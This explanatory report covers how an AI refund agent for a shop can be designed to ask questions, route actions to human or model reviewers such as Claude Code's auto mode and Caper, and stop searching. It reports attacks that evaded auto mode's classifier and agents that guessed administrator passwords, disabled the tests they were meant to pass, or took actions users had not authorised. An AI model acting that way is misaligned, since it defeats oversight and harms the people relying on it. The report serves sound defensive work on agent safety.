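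Agents are particularly unlikely to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. When Huang and colleagues removed a restriction from the instructions, agents finished 77.5% of the runs, and every finished run broke the restriction, which the agents didn't know about. Giving complete instructions to every agent that asked for anything would have raised the share of fully successful runs only from zero to about 3%. The shop therefore can't count on its agent to ask whether refunds to a different card are banned, but a gate on the payment tool enforces the ban whether or not the agent asks.

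In Anthropic's data from real use, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest ones, and it asks more often than people interrupt it. Claude itself classified its reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
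| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The last two reasons make up almost a quarter of the stops, and an operator can foresee many of them from the type of action. The shop can give the agent its credentials before the run and let a gate request approval. The increase with complexity suggests that Claude has some sense of when it needs help. However, Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

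### Two ways to score questions

Pu and colleagues also measured what the questions achieved, because a high rate of asking is not a good target. On the short tool tasks, the option to ask raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 asked far more questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet.

Telling the model about the user's availability changed this balance. When told the user was very busy, Sonnet asked 124 questions, and its average score on intermediate checks rose by 16.7 points. With the standard prompt, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. When told that the user was waiting to answer and that it should not guess, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Each extra question therefore added about 0.11 points between 124 and 186 questions, but only about 0.03 between 186 and 266. The shop could run the same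 comparison and stop where another question is no longer worth $2.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder skill of noticing during a task that information is missing and asking for it. Each of its 300 coding and database tasks has three to five gaps, and most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. For example, a user might ask for "quick pit stops" in a racing database that doesn't define "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had complete information, but 39% when it had to ask for the missing facts. On the coding tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%.

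These falls look so steep partly because one missed gap fails the whole task. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it finds all four only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report recall (the share of gaps that the agent asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that concerned a real gap). Their main score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

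An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking fifty questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 57.5%, with 61% recall and 54% precision.

Newer models do better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for this benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80 and GPT-6 Astra about 65.

Trinh and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task, without access to the database, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%. This result is compatible with the advice to ask before starting, as long as the agent reads first, then asks, and only then changes anything. The agents in Li and colleagues' better-performing version could read the project files before and between their questions.

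LHAW includes tasks that agents can complete despite the missing fact, so it can show when an agent asks needless questions. HiL-Bench is better at showing when an agent fails to ask a necessary question, because every gap in it needs an answer. Neither benchmark weights gaps by how much harm a wrong guess would do. In its own tests, the shop should count a missed question about a wholesale refund as far worse than a missed question about which help article to send.

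### Training models to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and task success all improved on new tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking in coding tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller and each test set had only 30 tasks.

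Leaving aside the final reward, the rewards favor asking a question if its chance of addressing a real gap is above 25%, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. That threshold is the same for an $8 refund and a $9,000 one. Training of this kind can teach a model to notice gaps, but the shop still has to specify how much is at stake in each request.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores each question by how much the reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the right answer. This measures how informative the reply is, which isn't always how useful it is for the decision. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also rewards questions that the user is likely to be able to answer. This is sensible, because a customer can say which grinder broke but probably not whether the warehouse has scanned the parcel. The paper's model matched GPT-5's success on incomplete software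 tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

A model can also learn to ask too readily, so tests must include complete instructions as well as vague ones. The method in *CLEAT* (2026) produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of cases across both types. Much of this work relies on simulated users, who may be more patient and better informed than real ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains a model with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, then tests it on real people who write their own requests and decide when to stop.

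### A procedure for the refund agent

The shop can write rules into the harness that determine when the agent should ask in most cases, without using a confidence number. A payment depends on what the customer wants, which item is faulty, how much to pay and where to send the money. The payment tool should reject a call until each of these has a value and a source, such as the customer's message or the order record. If the account shows two grinders and the customer hasn't said which is faulty, a few lines of code can detect the missing information, however confident the model is. A photograph of the wrong grinder would pass this check, so the agent should still be free to ask other questions.

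An agent should find out what a customer wants before it works out a refund amount or drafts an email. A customer who writes "My grinder arrived with a cracked lid" has not asked for a refund yet and may want a new lid instead.

**An agent should look up what the records can answer.** *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) includes the rule "Do not ask about data retrievable from tools" in its prompt. For example, the agent should check a delivery date itself and ask the customer only for information that no one else has.

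**An agent should group its remaining questions into one message.** Suppose $1.50 of the $2 cost of a question is the interruption and 50 cents is the effort of answering. Three questions then cost $6 if sent separately and $3 if sent together. The message should still list them separately, because Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was combining several into one.

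**An agent should check again before each commitment whether it needs to ask.** Its lookups may have revealed a problem that nobody could see at the start, such as an expired card. The last good moment to ask is just before the payment, when the agent knows the most and has committed nothing. In the café example, that is before the first of the ten refunds.

**An agent should keep working while its question is open.** It can calculate the refund and draft the email, as long as it doesn't send anything. Having other work to do can also be a reason to ask sooner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses an agent that can search records, ask a person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. In one example, a step of delay, an interruption and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. The search has a 50% chance of finding the fact,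 and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, for an average total penalty of 3.1 against 3.3 for asking first. If it has one step of other work left, it should ask first, for 3.55 against 3.60, because the person can answer while the agent works.

The difference is small, and the model assumes that every answer is correct, but the result qualifies the rule about lookups. The agent should still do quick lookups first. If a search would be slow and the agent has other work to do, it should send the question at once, search whenever the person is unavailable, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

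Once the agent has asked a question, it has already interrupted the person, so withdrawing the question saves only the effort of answering and the rest of the wait. According to Wang and colleagues, another search is worthwhile if its chance of success multiplied by that saving exceeds its cost. If answering takes 50 cents of effort and the agent expects to wait four more hours at 5 cents an hour, the saving is 70 cents. A 2-cent search is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3%.

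If no reply arrives, the harness needs somebody else to ask.

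## Choosing who reviews a paused action

When a gate pauses a payment, a person, a second model or a fixed rule can approve or reject it. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, people approved most of the dangerous requests they saw, while a second model blocked most of them. The shop should probably use fixed rules wherever code can check a request, a second model for most of the rest, and a person for the few payments where a mistake would be expensive.

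A review is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes. Suppose 4% of the agent's grinder refunds are wrong, each wrong refund loses the shop $90, and each review costs $2. Before that cost, a review saves the shop an average of $3.60 if the manager catches every mistake, but only 49 cents if the manager catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did. At the testers' rate, the shop loses an average of about $1.51 per review.

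### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Information available | Time to answer | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Fields in the request and the shop's records | Milliseconds | Misses whatever nobody wrote a rule for |
| Second model | Whatever the harness passes on | Seconds | Misjudges what somebody agreed to |
| User or employee | The prompt, and what they know about the task | Seconds to hours | Approves out of habit |
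| Specialist | The whole case, and their expertise | Hours or days | Is unavailable, so cases pile up |

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source checker whose 170 rules run in a few milliseconds. It gave the right verdict in 95% of Yang's own 300 test scenarios. But many instructions don't fit into rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, and human labels suggest that the true share is much lower. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because that instruction depends on a file's contents, not its location.

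Users know what they meant, but they often can't tell what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

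The refund agent gets its task from the customer, who can say which grinder broke but has an interest in the payment, so an employee has to approve it. A specialist, such as a fraud analyst, might notice a pattern that a shop manager would miss. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance than in software, where people can run the code to see if it works.

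### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing most human approvals with an automatic reviewer, auto mode. Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

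The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The remaining counts follow from Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

A tired person is a poor backup for the automatic reviewer. Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers did worse on the commands that auto mode allowed, blocking 5% of them compared with 15% of the rest.

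The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands early on. Some may not have understood what they were approving. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier findings that displaying a request doesn't ensure that users understand it and that repeated warnings get less attention.

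Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so they might have read less carefully than people protecting their own database. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a gate that blocks everything would score 100%. But auto mode blocked very few harmless actions in Anthropic's separate tests on real work, which suggests that excessive blocking doesn't explain its score. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the ranking would probably hold in other settings, but the shop shouldn't assume that its manager catches exactly 13.6% of bad refunds. It can measure the manager's rate by occasionally adding a false claim, with the payment disabled, to the manager's queue.

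Data from ordinary usage is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts are for safe commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

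Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

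Two outside companies tested auto mode with deliberate attacks. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards off, so the models provided nearly all of that protection.

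No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with human testers. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests don't make people safer. He noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to install a helper package that secretly steals data.

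### How the automatic gate works

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies the operator's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and file edits in the working folder. Everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because it would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

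Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have found it in a search or made it up.

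The shop would have to adapt this design, because the refund agent's user messages come from customers. The reviewer should get the shop's policy, the proposed payment and the order record. The customer's email should be included but marked as an unverified claim, so that the reviewer doesn't treat a line such as "your manager approved this by phone" as an instruction.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning. Anthropic tested an early version on harmless calls from its own staff, on real actions that had gone beyond what a user authorised, and on simulated data theft.

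| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Unauthorised actions missed (of 52) | Data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 unauthorised actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not consented to overwriting the project's history.

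When an action is blocked, the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next request. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but not the session total.

These limits rarely trigger by chance. If each harmless call had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance that three particular calls in a row would all be blocked would be about 1 in 15 million. Three blocks therefore suggest that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier lacks a fact about the user's systems. Either is a good reason to involve a person, who hasn't already had to respond to fifty routine prompts.

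According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Giving the reviewer better evidence

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on difficult cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the target or scope unclear, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of the agent's 142 unsafe actions (81.0%).

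Fifty-one of those 115 were file edits that never reached the classifier. When the usual command was missing, for example, the agent edited the file that listed the stored items. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed allowed and forbidden targets close together. The test also predates Anthropic's improvements over the summer. It still gives the shop a reason to put the same check on every action that could lead to the same result, since an agent that can't issue a refund might email a promise to pay one.

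A stricter reviewer doesn't help much if it lacks the relevant facts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 102 coding tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy without network access. It then gives a second model a short report of what changed, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When they used Caper in Claude Code instead of the built-in classifier, the share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%. Both reviewers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result compares the two designs and doesn't measure the Claude classifier that Anthropic tested.

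In a separate test harness, Caper wrongly blocked the command in 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of them because it could not tell the twins apart. The median approval took 3.2 seconds. A weaker reviewer model also blocked far fewer safe commands when it had the report, but it still let about a third of the dangerous tasks end in harm.

The shop can't try out a payment and roll it back, but it can calculate the effect. A manager has little to check in a prompt that reads "Refund $80 to the original card", but can see the mistake at once if it reads "This would bring refunds on order 4417 to $160, and the customer paid $80".

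Cursor, another coding tool, lets its reviewer model open files before deciding. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't report how many dangerous actions it misses. They reran cases to find inconsistent verdicts, which usually meant the written policy was unclear. The shop should also rerun cases before it trusts a reviewer model with refunds.

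### Sorting actions into execute, ask and refuse

A reviewer that can only allow or block has no good answer for a legitimate action that needs somebody's consent. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to choose between executing an action, asking a person and refusing. It gives each choice a probability. If refusing is the most likely choice, the action doesn't run. Otherwise the system calculates

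q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least as high as a threshold that the operator sets. (This q is a probability, not the cost of asking.) Suppose the model gives 55% to executing a refund, 35% to asking and 10% to refusing. Then q is 0.61, so the refund goes ahead with a threshold of 0.38 but goes to a person with a threshold of 0.68. Changing the threshold never turns a refusal into a payment.

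Chen and colleagues collected 9,203 actions from agents working on copies of real business software and from existing safety tests. Two language models labelled each action. The researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set.

| Test and reviewer | Correct choices | Asked when it should execute | Executed when it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
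| Main test, Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Unfamiliar email service, Safety Sentry | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Unfamiliar email service, Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Much of Safety Sentry's lead over Opus in the main test is probably because it was trained on thousands of examples with the same kind of labels, and Opus was not. Its smaller lead on the email service is a fairer guide to how it would handle a new shop. Each review took 1.57 seconds, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own step.

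The best balance between the two errors came at a threshold of 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. This matches the earlier calculation that an action with higher stakes needs a higher threshold. But q is still a model's confidence, even though it comes from a different model than the agent, so the shop would have to test it on its own refunds. At the main test's error rate, about 50 of every 1,000 actions that needed a person's consent would go ahead without it. That may be acceptable for help articles, but wholesale refunds need a fixed rule that the model can't override.

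### When nobody answers

If nobody replies to a request for approval, the harness can deny the action, allow it, keep waiting, or take a similar action that the shop can undo. The choice depends on how much harm a delay would do compared with a mistake.

Suppose a customer wants a $900 refund on an order that their bank is already reviewing, and the manager is away for three days. There is a 30% chance that the bank will also return the money, in which case the shop pays twice.

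In another case, a café owner's $300 grinder has failed, and the owner needs a refund today to replace it. The shop's manager is away for five hours, and each hour of waiting costs the shop $10 in lost goodwill. Records show that 1% of such claims are false, and refunding a false claim is $320 worse for the shop than refunding a true one. The agent could instead offer credit towards a new grinder, and the shop could cancel that credit until the grinder ships.

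| Choice | Disputed $900 order | Café's $300 grinder |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | $270 (30% of $900) | $3.20 (1% of $320) |
| Keep waiting | $36 (72 hours at 50 cents) | $50 (5 hours at $10) |
| Deny and explain why | $20 in annoyance | $200 in lost business |
| Offer a reversible substitute | None available | $2.50 ($2 for handling, and 1% of $50) |

For the disputed order, the agent should deny the refund and tell the customer that the bank is handling the claim. For the café, the harm comes from delay. Asking made sense when an answer cost $2, because going ahead has an expected cost of $3.20, but waiting at a cost of $50 does not. The credit is slightly better than paying, and safer if the shop's records are wrong. If 5% of such claims are false, going ahead costs $16 and the credit costs $4.50.

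The shop has to choose these defaults in advance for each action in its table. Its cap of $100 per order would stop the café's refund unless the shop had written an exception. Going ahead by default invites abuse, because a dishonest customer could learn to send claims at night. Payments made by default should count towards the daily cap.

Software usually denies an action by default. Claude Code denies the action if the classifier returns no verdict. When repeated blocks reach the limit in a session with nobody to ask, the action doesn't run and Claude carries on with other work. If the checker or its backup model fails, Yang's system sends the action for review and never approves it silently. The system can also propose a safer version of a blocked command, much as the agent offers the café credit.

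These defaults suit coding, where an action that doesn't run usually leaves things as they were. They would be wrong for the customer whose grinder gets very hot, because withholding the warning is more dangerous than sending it.

### When an approval expires

An approval can go out of date before the agent pays, for example if a colleague refunds the customer by phone. The harness should store each approval with the facts behind it. For a refund, these are the order, the amount, the recipient, the total already refunded and whether the bank has an open dispute. Just before paying, the harness should check these facts again and cancel the approval if any has changed. It should also lock the order until the payment has gone through, so that nobody can issue another refund. Each approval should cover one payment, because the reviewer agreed to only one refund.

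When Claude Code's classifier allows a network connection, Claude Code reuses that verdict only until new content enters the conversation. Changing the permission mode or the rules cancels every stored verdict. Rechecking this often is sensible when a check takes seconds, but a manager shouldn't have to approve a refund again just because the customer wrote "thanks". A person's approval should lapse only when a relevant fact changes or a fixed time has passed.

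Standing permissions can go out of date too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work that found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. If the shop allows small refunds without review during a product recall, that permission should end when the recall ends.

### Supervising the run instead of approving each step

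People who use Claude Code a lot tend to stop approving actions one by one. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, before auto mode became the default, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

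Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the two trends are partly linked because a user who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using it before their 750th session. The figures show how habits differ with experience, but they don't measure whether supervising a run prevents more harm than approving each step.

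Users made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works in coding because users can usually undo a bad edit after noticing it. A payment goes through in a second, so a manager watching the refund agent would see the mistake only after the money had left.

The shop can make supervision possible by holding each refund for 30 minutes before sending it. The manager looks through a list of pending refunds and their effects, and stops any that look wrong. Most customers won't notice the delay. But if the manager doesn't look, the refunds are sent anyway, so this suits only refunds that the shop would let the agent pay on its own.

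Approving a plan is another way to reduce interruptions, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. If a café owner returns ten grinders, the manager can approve one list of ten $80 refunds. The harness then checks each payment against the list and pauses the run if the agent tries to make an eleventh payment.

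## Stopping when more work is not worth its cost

An agent should stop searching when the next search would cost more than it is likely to gain, and a shop can calculate that point from its own records. Agents on their own often miss it. Some keep querying a source after judging its results useless, and others declare a task finished when it isn't. A check in the harness prevents both errors more reliably than an instruction to the agent.

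### A rule for a search that may be broken

Suppose a customer claims $6 for return postage, and the agent searches the shop's archive of scanned postal receipts. Finding the receipt is worth $1, because it saves an employee from checking the claim by hand. Each search costs 5 cents. When the archive works, a search finds the receipt half the time, since the agent must guess whether the clerk filed it by name, date or tracking number. But according to the shop's logs, the archive's index is broken on 20% of days and returns only other people's receipts.

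A useless result could come from a badly worded search or a broken archive. A working archive gives n useless results in a row with probability 0.5ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the archive is broken is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ).

The next search succeeds only if the archive works, and then only half the time.

| Useless results so far | Chance the archive is broken | Chance the next search succeeds | Expected gain, less the 5 cents |
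|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 35 cents |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 28 cents |
| 3 | 67% | 17% | 12 cents |
| 5 | 89% | 5.6% | 0.6 cents |
| 6 | 94% | 2.9% | −2.1 cents |

The agent should therefore stop after the sixth useless result. The 30 cents it has already spent don't matter, because it can't get them back. With this rule, the agent earns an average of 65 cents a case, compared with 35 cents if it searches once and 52 cents if it searches up to twenty times.

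The stopping point doesn't depend much on what the receipt is worth. If it were worth $10 instead of $1, the agent should stop after nine useless results. The success rate of a working archive matters more. If only one search in five succeeded, a useless result would be weaker evidence about the archive, and the agent should stop after twelve. The shop can get both this rate and the 20% from its logs, without relying on the model's confidence estimate.

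The agent only needs to look one search ahead here. It stops when it finds a useful result, and each useless result makes every later search less promising, so once a search isn't worth 5 cents, no later one will be. This assumes that the agent changes its wording each time, because repeating an identical search adds nothing.

The shortcut fails when later searches can become more valuable, as with the two fraud checks that were worth buying only as a pair. It can also fail if the archive might recover during the run.

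### Agents that judge results correctly but keep searching

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on their own judgments of a source. Seven agents answered questions that each required two facts. Each question had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. An agent could take up to eight actions per question, each a search, a keyword lookup or an answer.

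The researchers made the source fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' knowledge bases. Depending on the run, the source failed throughout, recovered after one to three results, failed from the third result on, or never failed. Always giving up early and never giving up would each do badly in some of these conditions.

They recorded the agents' judgments separately from their actions. After a result, they copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the run. Agents called 97% to 100% of a failing source's results useless. Most of them also recognised useful paragraphs, so they weren't just calling everything useless.

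Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer on at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right. For three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answering at this point succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time.

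Llama-3.1-8B answered immediately at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured doing so. Overestimating the value of searching therefore doesn't fully explain its failure to stop.

In ordinary runs, it is hard to tell whether an agent stops because of a streak of useless results or because of the number of steps it has taken, since the streak grows with each step. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. For example, an agent might judge all four results useless in one run, and only the second useful in another. An agent that stops based on step count alone is equally likely to answer at that point in both runs, whereas one that stops because of the streak is more likely to answer in the first.

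Without help, the four open models were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to answer after an unbroken streak of useless results. That can be reasonable, because an agent that has already found something useful may know enough to answer. A separate analysis allowed for this and found that each extra useless result made the smaller models one or two percentage points less likely to answer, when it should have made them more likely to.

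### What prompts change, and what enforcement changes

The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search might have seemed to carry no penalty. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried giving the agents more information.

| Addition to the prompt | Effect |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two small models barely changed. Qwen3-8B often answered before a recovering source had returned anything genuine |
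| The limit, a counter and the penalty for not answering | On a failing source, 51% to 79% of the small models' answers came on the last action |
| "Answer after five useless results in a row", in words | Two of the four open models followed it in part |
| All the budget information, plus a price for each search | Small models still answered at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever the evidence |
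| A running count of useless results | The small models still didn't stop because of the count |

When the researchers doubled the stated budget, the median point at which the small models answered on a failing source moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many tool calls but were no more successful. Because a stated budget can determine when an agent stops, it works better as a last limit than as the usual way to end a search.

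The researchers then built the five-result rule into the harness. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, it could only answer. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six conditions.

| Model | No help | Budget in the prompt | Rule in the prompt | Rule in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.192 | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.263 | 0.312 | 0.267 | 0.328 |
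| Qwen3-8B | 0.448 | 0.464 | 0.439 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.509 | 0.581 | 0.526 | 0.572 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.501 | Not tested | Tested on fewer questions | 0.598 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 0.632 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.653 |

Enforcing the rule raised success for every model, though Sonnet 5's gain could be due to chance. Enforcement didn't always beat stating the budget, and it did much worse for Qwen2.5-7B because that model's main fault was answering too early. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better with a stated price than with the enforced rule (0.663 against 0.611 on the same 200 questions), although improvements in how the harness parsed its replies account for some of the difference.

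The main advantage of enforcement is that it doesn't depend on the deadline. When the budget doubled, agents under the enforced rule stopped at about the same action as before. For all four open models, using the enforced rule and the stated budget together gave a score that was the best or within 0.003 of the best.

The rule may work without the model's judgment. Zhang and colleagues replaced that judgment with a crude test, counting a result as useless if it contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words, and the rule worked about as well. The shop could similarly check whether each receipt contains the customer's name or tracking number.

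A limit of five does not suit every source. When the source recovered only after five failures, the rule stopped the agent just too soon, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 0.410 to 0.197. Not all agents ignore the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 partly responded to it on its own, but still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

The main results held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, but both tests use small knowledge bases and let the agent fall back on its memory. A refund agent can't answer from memory whether a customer paid for postage. When it stops searching, it has to ask the customer, pass the claim to an employee or pay the $6 as a goodwill gesture. The shop should decide in advance which of these the agent will do.

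### Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop

Coding agents also keep working after they have seen enough evidence to conclude that they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable software repairs and introduced faults into the environment, such as making the source folder read-only. For each fault, they defined in advance what evidence would be enough. With the read-only folder, the agent had to have an edit refused, then either check who owned the folder or try to change its permissions and be refused.

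Across eight models, 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help gathered enough evidence to show it, but 33.5% still continued to the limit of 80 steps. On average, agents had this evidence after seven or eight steps. Some went on to guess administrator passwords or disable the tests they were supposed to pass, and every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

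Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that hit a limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs with unsafe requests after hitting a limit fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. This effect is much larger than that of most prompts in the question-answering test, perhaps because the tool made clear that an agent could end a run without completing the task.

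The tool had almost no effect on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. For that model, Chen and colleagues had the harness check for the evidence and prompt the agent to review what work remained. After they repaired the environment, the model's success rate was 21.8% with this monitor and 7.6% without it.

The hand-off tool also caused a few agents to give up on faults that a retry would have cleared. Almost all the hand-off messages named the problem, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had done and checked. The refund agent's hand-off form should therefore require it to list the searches it tried, the payments it made and what remains unknown.

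### Choosing how many sources to consult

An agent with several sources also has to decide how many are worth using, and ranking them by relevance isn't enough because it ignores cost. Suppose a fraud report has a 60% chance of being useful and costs 70 cents, while a courier record has a 30% chance and costs 5 cents. If each useful result adds $1, the agent should read only the courier record. But any relevance cutoff low enough to include the courier record would also include the fraud report.

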